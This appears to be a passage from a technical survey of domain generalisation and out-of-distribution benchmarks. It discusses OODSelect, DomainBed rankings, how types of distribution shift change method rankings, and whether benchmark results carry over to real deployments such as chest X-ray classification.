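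The experiments in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) follow this pattern. When the researchers added another domain in which colour mostly agreed with the label, standard methods still did far worse in the reversed domain than elsewhere. When they added a second domain with mostly reversed colours, most of that gap disappeared. Whether a dataset is well specified therefore depends partly on which domains are in the training set, so its name alone isn't enough to tell.

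The scoring method matters too. A later study, also led by Salaudeen, measured a correlation of 0.98 between ID and OOD accuracy on CivilComments when it scored all the test comments together. By the line criterion, that version of the benchmark is misspecified. But ERM's accuracy on the worst demographic group is far below its average, so the worst-group score reveals a problem that the average obscures.

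The test domains in DomainBed may also not be new to the models. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition requires an unseen test domain but does not address pretrained weights, which may carry information about that domain. For example, when photographs are the held-out domain in PACS, a network pretrained on millions of photographs has already seen images of that kind. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* reports that scores have risen dramatically with models pretrained on web-scale data, but that it is unclear whether the fine-tuning methods have improved.

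### How OODSelect finds hidden reversals

OOD accuracy can rise with ID accuracy across models even when the test set contains harmful shifts. Suppose model A has 80% ID accuracy and model B has 90%. On 70% of the OOD images, A scores 70% and B scores 85%. On the other 30%, a spurious feature's correlation with the label has reversed, and B relies on that feature more, so A scores 60% and B scores 50%. Over all the OOD images, A scores 67% and B scores 74.5%. B has higher overall accuracy both ID and OOD, although it does worse than A on the 30% of OOD images where the correlation reversed.

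Salaudeen and colleagues built a procedure called OODSelect to look for such groups without knowing in advance what defines them:

1. Train many different models on the same training data and measure the ID accuracy of each.
2. Run every model on every OOD example and record the results in a table Z, with a row for each model and a column for each example. An entry is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong.
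3. Give each example j a selection value s_j, which is 1 if the example belongs to the subset and 0 if it does not. A model's accuracy on the subset is the average of its entries in the selected columns.
4. For a fixed subset size S, search for the selection that makes the correlation between ID accuracy and subset accuracy as low as possible. Both accuracies are on the rescaled axes used for accuracy on the line.

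There are far too many subsets to try them all. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore let each s_j take any value between 0 and 1 and use gradient descent to minimise

corr(ID accuracy, subset accuracy) + λ(S − Σ s_j)²,

where the second term keeps the subset close to the required size. They choose the subset using 60% of the models, compare settings of the procedure on another 20%, and report the correlation for the remaining 20%.

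The image models ranged from AlexNet to vision transformers and the text models from BERT to GPT-2, with up to 4,200 models per dataset. The table shows the largest subset for which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. The last column gives the same subset's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it.

| OOD test data | Models | Correlation, all examples | Largest subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
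|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 710 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, LabelMe photographs | 4,200 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, one location | 2,980 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
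| PACS, sketches | 2,804 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The X-ray models learned from four collections to tell whether an image shows any abnormal finding, and the OOD images came from a fifth. The correlations in the paper's main plot, 0.86 on all the images and −0.60 on the 55,000, differ slightly from those in the table.

Salaudeen and colleagues say that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions. That holds for most of the datasets, but at Camelyon17's hospital 5 the rank correlation on the largest subset is positive. The largest subset with a clearly negative rank correlation has 15,000 patches, or 10% of the data. PACS shows hardly any sign of a hidden reversal, and the researchers warn that such a small selection may not be informative.

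A large subset can show a negative correlation even if models with higher ID accuracy do worse on only a small part of it, because adding images that every model gets right does not remove the correlation. Suppose one model is right on 70 of 100 images and a model with higher ID accuracy is right on 50. If we add 900 easy images that both classify correctly, their accuracies become 97% and 95%, so the model with higher ID accuracy is still behind. Similarly, the harm in the subset of 55,000 X-rays could be concentrated in a much smaller number of images, with easy ones making up the rest.

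### Could an optimiser always find a bad subset?

A search through tens of thousands of images for a subset with a negative correlation seems almost certain to find one. Salaudeen and colleagues compared their subsets with random ones of the same size, which kept the usual positive correlation (0.84 for 55,000 X-rays and 0.90 for 1,500 camera-trap photographs). This rules out subset size as the cause of the negative correlation, but it doesn't rule out the search itself, because the random subsets weren't selected for their correlation.

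The results on held-out models are a better answer. If the optimiser had only collected images that a few strong models happened to get wrong, the correlation should have turned positive again for models not used in the selection, but it stayed negative. Similar architectures might share accidental errors, so the researchers also used separate architecture families for selection and testing, for example by selecting images with ResNets and testing on other architectures. This changed the strength of the correlation, but they report that it did not change their conclusions.

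So the search does not always succeed, and where it does, something about the images makes models with better ID performance do worse on them. But the researchers held out only models, not X-rays. They chose the X-rays based on how models performed on them, and did not check whether new X-rays of the same kind would show the same reversal. That check would need a rule for identifying X-rays of that kind, and OODSelect produces only a list of images.

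Alternatively, the selected images may just be difficult. Salaudeen and colleagues tested this with subsets of the images that the most models got wrong. In small subsets, the correlation was zero because nearly every model failed on every image. In larger ones it was sometimes negative, reaching −0.44 for 7,500 X-rays, but OODSelect's subset of the same size had a correlation of −0.98, and difficulty cannot explain that difference. The comparison is less convincing at Camelyon17's hospital 5, where the rank correlation was −0.74 for the 2,500 hardest patches and +0.26 for OODSelect's 2,500.

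Wrong test labels could produce a reversal without any spurious feature. If an X-ray shows disease but is labelled "no finding", a better model is more likely to recognise the disease and be marked wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues believe that their comparison with the hardest images rules out label noise, but an optimiser searching for a negative correlation would favour mislabelled images like this one.

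One of their other results counts against this explanation. They tested vision-language models that had no training on these tasks, and the models' accuracy on the ID X-rays correlated positively with their accuracy on the selected ones (0.94). If wrong labels were the cause, the better vision-language models should also have scored worse on the selected X-rays. A spurious feature learned from the training images would affect only the models trained on them. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that the vision-language models could read X-rays reasonably well.

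The selected images have some things in common. In the camera-trap data, they include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the images left out tend to show the animal centred and in daylight. In the X-rays, a label for less common conditions of the membrane around the lungs applied to 68% of the subset, compared with 61% of all the OOD images. The subset also differed significantly in the proportions of patients by sex and race and in the proportion of images with medical devices. But with so many images, even a slight difference can be statistically significant, and none of these properties comes close to defining the subset. When the researchers asked language models to describe what set the selected images apart, the answers were inconsistent, and one of the descriptions for VLCS, a collection of ordinary photographs, was "x-ray or radiographic".

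Test images can be unusual without causing a reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues also picked the images farthest from the training data in CLIP's representation, and the correlation on these was often positive. Yu and colleagues found something similar when they split PACS by category instead of by a spurious feature. Methods that rank models without labels worked fairly well on each category, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79, although they had failed on groups defined by strong spurious correlations.

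OODSelect therefore gives good evidence that hidden reversals exist, especially in the chest X-rays and CivilComments, but weaker evidence that spurious features cause all of them.

### Known shortcuts in question answering

If researchers already know which shortcuts models take, they can check directly whether an OOD dataset reveals them. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) did this for question answering, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a given passage. They used ten models trained on SQuAD, a standard dataset for the task. Five were among the most downloaded on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the researchers trained the other five.

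They measured reliance on five shortcuts that earlier work had documented. These include choosing a phrase near words that appear in the question, and choosing the first name or place of the right type, such as the first person mentioned when the question begins with "Who". For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut solves and those it does not, and used the relative drop in accuracy from the first set to the second as a measure of reliance. This measure is reasonable but imperfect, because questions that a shortcut doesn't solve may also be harder in other ways.

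The researchers then ranked the ten models by average reliance on the shortcuts and by accuracy on each of five OOD datasets. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they disagree on all of them. They also trained a new model on each dataset to see how much it would rely on the same shortcuts.

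| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Shortcut reliance of a model trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Ten models form 45 pairs. TriviaQA scores put about 41 of them in the same order as the shortcut ranking, ID validation scores on SQuAD about 38, and NaturalQuestions scores about 25, which is hardly more than chance. The three-pair difference between TriviaQA and SQuAD could easily be luck. The gap between SQuAD and the two weakest datasets is much larger, so using either of those as the OOD test would have revealed less about shortcuts than the ID score did. Averaging all five OOD datasets gave 0.76, no better than AdversarialQA alone.

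A benchmark can agree well with the overall ranking of models by shortcut reliance without giving its highest score to the least reliant model. NewsQA agrees fairly well overall, but its highest score went to T5-Large, whose average reliance on shortcuts was 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for the least reliant model, a version of ELECTRA. (The paper describes the increase as 23%, but these figures give 29%.) SearchQA agrees poorly overall, yet it ranks that ELECTRA model first.

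An OOD dataset can fail to reveal a model's reliance on a shortcut because the shortcut also works there. Štefánik and colleagues found the same kinds of shortcut in the OOD datasets as in SQuAD, so relying on them could even raise a model's OOD score. But this doesn't explain the ranking in the table, since TriviaQA was the best test even though a model trained on it relied on shortcuts almost five times as much as one trained on SQuAD. The researchers suspect that format matters more, because SearchQA and NaturalQuestions contain unusual separators or references and may mostly test whether a model can handle them. The study covers ten fairly small models and only shortcuts that were already known.

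### Is a benchmark without harmful shifts faulty?

A correlation that survives in most new domains may be worth using. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, give the example of wildlife cameras. The background of an image shows the type of habitat, which helps to predict the species, even though the background varies from camera to camera and so might look spurious. A conservation group that plans to install cameras in similar forests would be right to prefer a model that uses this information. For that group, a benchmark on which ERM wins could accurately predict which method will do best in deployment.

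Whether a benchmark is misspecified therefore depends on its purpose. Test data without harmful shifts can show which model works best under similar conditions, but not whether a method for removing spurious features works. Neither a gain over ERM on such data nor the lack of one shows whether the method removed a spurious feature.

Salaudeen and colleagues reply that good average performance is too narrow a standard. For example, an association between occupation and gender may hold in both the training and test data because both come from the same society. A model that relies on it will do well on average but still make more errors about people who don't fit the pattern. The same concern applies to patients with a collapsed lung and no chest drain, however rare they are in the test set.

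This is a good reason to report results for subgroups. But the audit's first recommendation, to prioritise benchmarks without accuracy on the line, selects datasets on which ignoring some feature is likely to help. A method that outperforms others on these datasets has shown that it can ignore a misleading feature, which is worth knowing, but the results can't show how often a new task contains such a feature.

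Even unlabelled data from the new domain may not settle whether to keep a feature. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) describes simulations with a covariate X that partly reflects an unobserved cause. Keeping X is better if the hidden cause shifts, but dropping it is better if X itself shifts a lot. The researchers constructed pairs of shifts that change the observed inputs identically. Their method uses the new inputs to decide whether to keep X, so it made the same choices in both cases, and its error fell between those of always keeping X and always dropping it.

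## Why the ranking of methods changes between benchmarks

Ignoring a feature helps on some new data and hurts on other data, so two training methods that favour different features can swap ranks from one benchmark to the next. Suppose methods A and B both produce networks with 95% in-distribution accuracy, but A's networks rely on shape and B's on texture. If the textures change, as when paintings replace photographs, A scores 90% and B scores 60%. The scores are reversed if the shapes change instead, as when objects are photographed from unusual angles.

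Let p be the share of a benchmark's datasets in which texture changes, and suppose that shape changes in all the others. A's average is then 60 + 30p and B's is 90 − 30p, so A wins if p is above one half. With seven datasets, the averages are:

| Datasets with a change in texture | Datasets with a change in shape | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 81.4% | 68.6% |
| 4 | 3 | 77.1% | 72.9% |
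| 3 | 4 | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| 2 | 5 | 68.6% | 81.4% |

Replacing one dataset can change the winner, although both methods stay exactly the same.

Repeating the training runs makes the average over the same seven datasets more precise, but it does not show whether the ranking would hold on other datasets. Suppose each accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points. With three runs per dataset, A's average lead of 4.3 points in the second row has a standard error of only 0.6 points, and a hundred runs would reduce it to 0.1. If we instead treat the seven datasets as a sample of the tasks that people might have, the standard error is 12 points, because A is 30 points better on four datasets and 30 points worse on three. Only more datasets can reduce this error, and it would take about 1,000 of them to reach one point. Even an exact average would be of little use to someone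 whose images will change only in texture, because A is 30 points better on those images.

### DomainBed's results

The differences between real methods are smaller, but they also change sign between datasets. When DomainBed appeared in 2020, researchers were testing new methods on different datasets and choosing settings in different ways, often without explaining how. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ERM beat the best published result on each of the four datasets where they made the comparison. On Office-Home, it scored 67.5%, against 65.5% for the best earlier method. They attributed this to a larger network, stronger image augmentation and careful tuning, and said other methods might gain from the same changes.

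All nine methods were then compared under equal conditions. The table shows results for six of them on the five datasets that are not made from handwritten digits. Settings were chosen using held-out data from the training domains. Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, MMD penalises differences between domains in the distribution of the network's features, and DANN is designed to produce features that cannot be used to tell the domains apart.

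| Method | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Mean of all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 77.7% | 86.0% | 68.6% | 46.4% | 41.8% | 67.2% |
| Mixup | 77.7% | 84.3% | 69.0% | 48.9% | 39.6% | 67.1% |
| ERM | 77.4% | 85.7% | 67.5% | 47.2% | 41.2% | 67.0% |
| MMD | 76.7% | 85.0% | 67.7% | 49.3% | 39.4% | 66.8% |
| DANN | 78.7% | 84.6% | 65.4% | 48.4% | 38.4% | 66.4% |
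| Group DRO | 77.2% | 84.1% | 66.9% | 47.0% | 33.7% | 65.5% |

DANN ranked first of the nine methods on VLCS and last on Office-Home, while MMD ranked first on Terra Incognita and last on VLCS. Some of these differences could be noise, since MMD's standard error on Terra Incognita was 1.4 points, but the 3.6-point gap between Mixup and DANN on Office-Home is too large to be noise.

Mixup and ERM are a real example of a pair like methods A and B. Mixup's lead over ERM on these five datasets ranges from −1.6 to +1.7 points, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1.6. The mean lead is therefore almost useless for predicting which of the two would do better on a sixth dataset of the same sort.

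The ranking also depends on how the experimenter chooses the settings. IRM shows this most clearly:

| Rule for choosing settings | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, mean of seven | IRM, mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Leaving out one training domain at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Data from the hidden domain (oracle) | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

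IRM ranks eighth of the nine methods under ID validation and second under the oracle. Some of its 20 settings evidently produced networks that largely ignored colour, but these were not selected by ID validation. The oracle result also depends on a single dataset, Colored MNIST. Without it, IRM would be 1.8 points behind ERM instead of 0.3 ahead.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Choosing settings is itself a learning problem and requires an assumption about how the new domain relates to the training domains. Someone who reads that IRM beats ERM on Colored MNIST needs to know that the settings were chosen using labelled data from the hidden domain.

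### Starting from other pretrained weights

DomainBed's networks for photographs and drawings start from weights trained to classify ImageNet photographs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* examines how much of the final score comes from those weights. On Office-Home, training only the last layer with ERM, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged, gave 67.9%, while training the whole network gave 65.5%. On the sketches in PACS, which look much less like ImageNet, the figures were 45.9% and 77.1%. A method could therefore gain on Office-Home just by changing the pretrained features less, without learning anything useful from the differences between domains.

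The researchers then compared ten methods starting from two new sets of pretrained weights, one for ResNet-50 and one for a vision transformer. Both sets came from self-supervised pretraining, which uses ImageNet's images but not their category labels. The table shows each method's rank by average accuracy over five datasets.

| Method | ResNet-50, pretrained with labels | ResNet-50, self-supervised | Vision transformer, self-supervised |
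|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CORAL | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Fishr | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| SagNet | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Mixup | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| ERM | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| RSC | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Group DRO | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| IRM | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| MMD | 10 | 5 | 10 |

RSC, which mutes the features that contribute most to each prediction during training, rose from seventh to second. Fishr, which matches the variation of the gradients across domains, beat ERM when training started from the old weights but lost to it when training started from the self-supervised ResNet-50 weights. Training from random weights on the two largest datasets produced a ranking that had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the old leaderboard, compared with 0.58 and 0.60 for the two rankings from self-supervised weights.

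The weights may not explain all of these changes. The new leaderboards also hold out two domains at a time on the larger datasets and use fewer random settings, and some of the old results come from other papers. Many ranks depend on tiny differences in score. With the vision transformer, the methods in second to seventh place are within 0.4 points of each other.

SWAD's first place is more convincing. It averages the network's weights over many training steps, which tends to end in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss. SWAD led the three leaderboards by 1.1 to 2.0 points, and it also came first when training started from random weights instead of pretrained ones, a change that reordered most of the other methods.

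### Video, sound and machine faults

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) conducted a similar study that goes beyond still images. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, they trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialised methods on six datasets that combine several kinds of input. One dataset shows people performing actions in three different kitchens, and another, HAC, shows actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters. A third contains the vibration and sound of motors under four operating conditions and is used to diagnose faults. The remaining three together form one task, judging a speaker's sentiment from video, audio and text.

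| Method | Kitchen actions, video and audio | HAC, video and audio | Motor faults | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.8% | 68.9% | 69.9% | 65.6% |
| MBCD | 64.9% | 70.2% | 69.1% | 62.3% |
| GMP | 62.6% | 68.7% | 77.5% | 62.4% |
| CMRF | 63.6% | 69.4% | 74.9% | 66.5% |
| MOOSA | 63.8% | 71.0% | 78.2% | 66.6% |

MBCD had the highest accuracy of all nine methods on the kitchen videos and the lowest on the motors, while GMP rose from sixth to second. The ranking can change even on the same videos. SimMMDG, another specialised method, dropped from second to seventh on HAC when the researchers blurred the picture.

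Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ERM and that none is consistently the best. Their results support the second conclusion well, but the first seems too pessimistic for some methods. MOOSA gained eight points on motor faults and four on the kitchen videos. MOOSA and CMRF both had higher mean accuracy than ERM in all ten comparisons with several training domains (four input combinations on each of the two action datasets, plus motors and sentiment). A method's advantage over ERM may therefore carry over to a new task more reliably than its position as the best of the nine, although picking out two methods after seeing the results makes them look better than they are.

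The choice of a pretrained model can matter far more than the choice among these methods. Without any training on the task, CLIP scored 91.1% on HAC, about 20 points more than MOOSA and close to the 92.8% of a network trained on the target domain. On the kitchen videos, CLIP scored 33.0%, 27 points less than ERM. CLIP's web training images probably included plenty of cartoons and animals, but the model could not tell apart similar actions filmed from the camera wearer's point of view.

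### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Some of these reversals may occur because the data changes in different ways across benchmarks. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of change. In diversity shift, features irrelevant to the label take new values, such as a new drawing style. In correlation shift, those features have familiar values but their relation to the label changes, as in Colored MNIST.

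Let z be such a feature, with density p in the training domain and q in the test domain. They measure the two shifts by

D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values of z that occur in only one of the domains,

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over values of z that occur in both.

D_div and D_cor both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose half the digits are red and half green in both domains, and that colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% at test. For each colour, each label's probability changes by 0.8, so the inner sum is 1.6. The weight √(p(z)q(z)) is 0.5 for each colour, so D_cor = ½ × (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 0.8. No colour is new, so D_div is 0. If every test digit were blue instead, D_div would be 1 and D_cor would be 0.

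Because z is unknown for real images, Ye and colleagues trained a network to predict which domain an image and its label came from, and estimated the two quantities from that network's features. For a change like the one from 90% to 10%, they obtained 0.67. By this measure, most of the benchmarks they examined have almost entirely one kind of shift. Diversity shift dominates in PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17, while correlation shift dominates in Colored MNIST, NICO (photographs of animals and vehicles) and a modified version of CelebA.

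The comparison covered ERM and 15 other methods on both groups of datasets. A method got +1 for each dataset where it scored above ERM's range (its mean plus or minus one standard error), −1 where it scored below that range, and 0 otherwise. No method had a positive total in both groups. The table lists the five methods that had a positive total in one group, with the difference between their mean accuracy and ERM's. VREx penalises differences in the training loss between domains.

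| Method | Diversity shift, total | Diversity shift, mean accuracy against ERM | Correlation shift, total | Correlation shift, mean accuracy against ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | +0.6 | −1 | −1.7 |
| MMD | +2 | −0.8 | −1 | +5.4 |
| SagNet | +1 | −0.1 | −2 | −1.1 |
| VREx | −1 | −0.5 | +1 | +8.6 |
| Group DRO | −1 | −1.6 | +1 | +0.6 |

By total score, all five methods switch between beating the baseline and falling below it when the type of shift changes. MMD also switches by mean accuracy, but in the opposite direction. Under diversity shift, it gained at most half a point on each of three datasets and lost 4.3 points on Terra Incognita, so it had more wins than losses but a lower mean than the baseline. Under correlation shift, it gained 21 points on Colored MNIST and lost a little on the other two datasets, so it had a higher mean despite having more losses than wins. Counting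 wins instead of averaging accuracies can therefore reverse a ranking too.

The evidence that the kind of shift causes the reversals is also weaker than the totals suggest. VREx and group DRO have positive totals only because of their results on Colored MNIST, and no method beat ERM by a large margin on CelebA or NICO. Ye and colleagues chose the settings for Colored MNIST and CelebA using data from the test domain, but used in-distribution validation data for PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita. IRM's results in DomainBed show how much the choice of validation data can matter on Colored MNIST.

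Other work supports the idea that the ranking of methods depends on the kind of shift. Ye and colleagues describe a concurrent study by Wiles and colleagues that separates spurious correlations, values that are rare in training and values that are absent from it, and they say its findings mostly agree with their own. In Kostin and colleagues' experiment with gene activity, the ranking of anchor regression and least squares reversed when only the direction of the shift changed.

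Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, trace where a network's errors on the test domains come from. They keep the trained network's features fixed and fit a new final classifier to labelled data from those domains. If this classifier does badly, the features have lost the necessary information. If it does well, they fit a single classifier to the training and test domains together, to check whether one could have worked for all of them. Any error beyond this joint classifier's error comes from the classifier learned in training.

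The main source of error varied with the method, the dataset, the strength of the penalty and the length of training. Many methods try to make features look the same in every domain. On Colored MNIST, most achieved this only for the training domains. On Camelyon17, they could also achieve it for the new hospital, but the features became less useful for recognising tumours there. A stronger penalty might therefore improve results on one dataset and worsen them on the other.

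### Disagreement between benchmarks for spurious correlations

Benchmarks built for the same purpose can also rank methods differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) started from published results in *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compared 22 methods by worst-group accuracy. DFR, the last-layer retraining method that Kirichenko and colleagues proposed, had the best result on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a larger collection of images of objects in settings such as grass, water and dim light. Across all the methods, scores on these two benchmarks were negatively correlated. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA, two of the most popular benchmarks, were only mildly correlated.

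Scores varied between methods on both benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points on Waterbirds and 5.8 on NICO++. The change in ranking is therefore not explained by near-equal scores, which would make a ranking nearly random.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark of this type. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree with others that pose a similar problem. To measure similarity, they train one model with ERM and another that gives more weight to examples from small groups. They then compare how well the two models predict the labels of the worst test group:

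K = log [P(labels | images, reweighted model) / P(labels | images, ERM model)].

A high K means that reweighting helps a lot, so the spurious correlation is probably a major reason for ERM's failure. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. Reweighting lowered accuracy on the worst group in NICO++, which suggests that those images are hard for some other reason. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a method that is good at removing a spurious correlation to do well on NICO++.

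One suggestion is for practitioners to compute K for their own data and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. In a test on eight datasets, this did at least as well on five as choosing the method with the best average over either all benchmarks or only the valid ones. The gains were small, and there was one large loss, on MetaShift, which contains cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. The method chosen by closest K scored 72.3% there, while the one with the best average over valid benchmarks scored 80.0%. Because of this loss, choosing by closest K was on average half a point worse over the eight datasets than choosing by the average over valid benchmarks.

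Choosing a method using a more closely matched benchmark might work better. Bell and colleagues made a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, which had the same K of 1.32. The best method differed between the two versions, but the copy's best method scored only 0.3 points lower than the best on Waterbirds, and the Waterbirds best method scored 2.0 points lower than the best on the copy.

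Both measures of similarity also have a practical drawback. K requires labelled images from every group, and Ye and colleagues' estimate requires labelled data from the new domain. Someone with such data could often use it to compare the candidate methods directly.

### Where rankings carry over

Rankings of image classifiers are sometimes very stable. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced a new test set, ImageNet-V2. On one version of it, none of the 13 models with the best scores on the original test set moved by more than one place. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reviews such evidence and adds that rankings are also largely the same whether a model must give the right label as its first guess or among its first five.

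ImageNet-V2 resembles ImageNet by design. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) deliberately made a very different dataset, *ImageNot*. Like ImageNet, it has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, but it shares none of ImageNet's classes. A program selected the images from the web by comparing their captions with definitions of the classes, and no human checked the labels, so many are wrong.

Nine well-known architectures, from AlexNet (2012) to recent networks, were trained from scratch on ImageNot with the same small tuning budget for each. Their accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but they ranked in the same order on both datasets. Their improvements relative to AlexNet also closely matched. When each accuracy was divided by AlexNet's on the same dataset, the results for the two datasets lay close to a line with a slope of 1.01 (correlation 0.99).

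This is strong evidence that progress in architectures did not depend on ImageNet's peculiarities. But Salaudeen and Hardt trained and tested each network on the same dataset, so the experiment compares ID accuracy on two tasks. A network that relied on backgrounds could do well on both. The result therefore does not contradict the reversals among methods for OOD generalisation, where relying on some features lowers test accuracy and relying on others does not.

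The two datasets have different classes, but both are large, varied collections of web images with the same number of classes and images per class. Salaudeen and Hardt note that earlier researchers who trained architectures from scratch on smaller and older datasets did not find such a close match.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, found weaker agreement on images that people had collected for practical purposes. They fine-tuned 19 ImageNet models on six such datasets and tuned each model extensively. Over the whole range of models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better. Among models with at least 70% ImageNet accuracy, the relation nearly disappeared on most of the datasets:

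| Dataset | Expected gain for 10 more points on ImageNet | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in human cells | 2.9 points | 0.26 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 1.1 | 0.17 |
| Melanoma | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Satellite images | 0.0 | 0.05 |

The datasets use different performance measures, all on a scale from 0 to 100. On the diabetic eye disease dataset, stronger augmentation of the training images added about three points, far more than a newer architecture did, which suggests that the better models had not already reached the highest possible score. Fang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet accuracy predicts performance well on other web images and less well on many real applications.

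A simple formula helps to reconcile these results. Write the accuracy of method m on dataset d as

accuracy = (ease of d) + (general quality of m) + (fit between m and d).

A dataset's ease is the same for every method, so it cannot affect the ranking. Two methods keep their order on a new dataset if the stronger one's advantage in general quality is larger than any advantage the weaker one has in fit. Methods A and B have the same general quality, so fit alone determines which one wins. AlexNet and the best architecture in the ImageNot study are 28 points apart on ImageNet, so the difference in fit would have to be very large to reverse their order. In DomainBed, the means of all nine methods lie within two points of one another, and Mixup's lead over ERM varies by about that much from one dataset to the next.

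### What an inference from a ranking assumes

Suppose a method beats ERM by two points on a benchmark, and the radiology department wants to use it for its pneumonia detector. The department can infer that the method will beat ERM there too only if the lead is large compared with how much it varies between datasets. It can estimate that variation from published results for each dataset, as in the comparison of Mixup with ERM. It can't use the error bars on the benchmark average, because they usually reflect only repeated runs.

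Expecting the method to keep its lead at the fourth hospital also means assuming that relying on the same kinds of feature lowers accuracy there and on the benchmark. If the method won because it doesn't rely on drawing style, its lead is no evidence that it won't rely on a metal token or a chest drain. If it won on a misspecified benchmark, where spurious features still help, it may even rely on such features more than ERM does. The visible signs of disease should also predict the diagnosis about as well as the intended features predicted the label in the benchmark. IRM, for example, lost nearly all of its lead on Colored MNIST when the digit determined the label.

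Another assumption is that the department will use the method under conditions similar to the benchmark's. It has to choose settings by a similar rule, which is impossible if the benchmark used labelled data from the test domain or records of a spurious feature that nobody at the three hospitals kept. Its network should start from similar pretrained weights, since changing the weights moved RSC and Fishr five places each in the ranking. The benchmark's score should also measure what the department cares about, which may be accuracy on a small group of patients rather than average accuracy.

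The department can check most of this from published papers and its own records, but not which features will change at the fourth hospital. A benchmark made from other data cannot show that, however many datasets it contains, so the department needs either images from that hospital or knowledge of its scanners, its patients and how its staff take X-rays.

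## Supplying the information that the training data lacks

Images from the fourth hospital can reduce the ambiguity even if nobody has labelled them. So can a radiologist who knows that a chest drain is a treatment and not a sign of disease. Apart from records of which domain each example came from, which IRM uses, researchers have tried four main kinds of extra information:

| Information added | How training uses it | Main weakness |
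|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled examples from new domains | Trains several predictors that fit the training labels but differ on the new examples | Somebody still has to choose one of them |
| Labels for the spurious feature, or a small balanced dataset | Gives more weight to rare combinations | Somebody must know the spurious feature and have examples of every combination |
| Examples that people have edited to change the label | Adds them to the training set | People tend to make the same few kinds of edit |
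| A person's judgement of a network's internal features | Removes the irrelevant ones | The person must be able to recognise them |

### Networks with different input gradients

Ordinary training returns one predictor and gives no sign that others fit the data equally well. Diversification methods train several predictors and penalise them for being alike. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues apply the penalty to the networks' input gradients. The input gradient ∇f(x) lists how much the output would change if each pixel of the image x changed slightly. For every pair of networks and every training image, the penalty is

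cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x)),

which is 0 if the two gradients are at right angles and 1 if they lie along the same line. With one input for shape and one for colour, a network that uses only shape has the gradient (1, 0) and one that uses only colour has (0, 1), so the penalty is 0. If the second network used both equally, its gradient would be (1, 1) and the penalty would be ½. For very small random changes to the image, right angles also mean that the two outputs vary independently.

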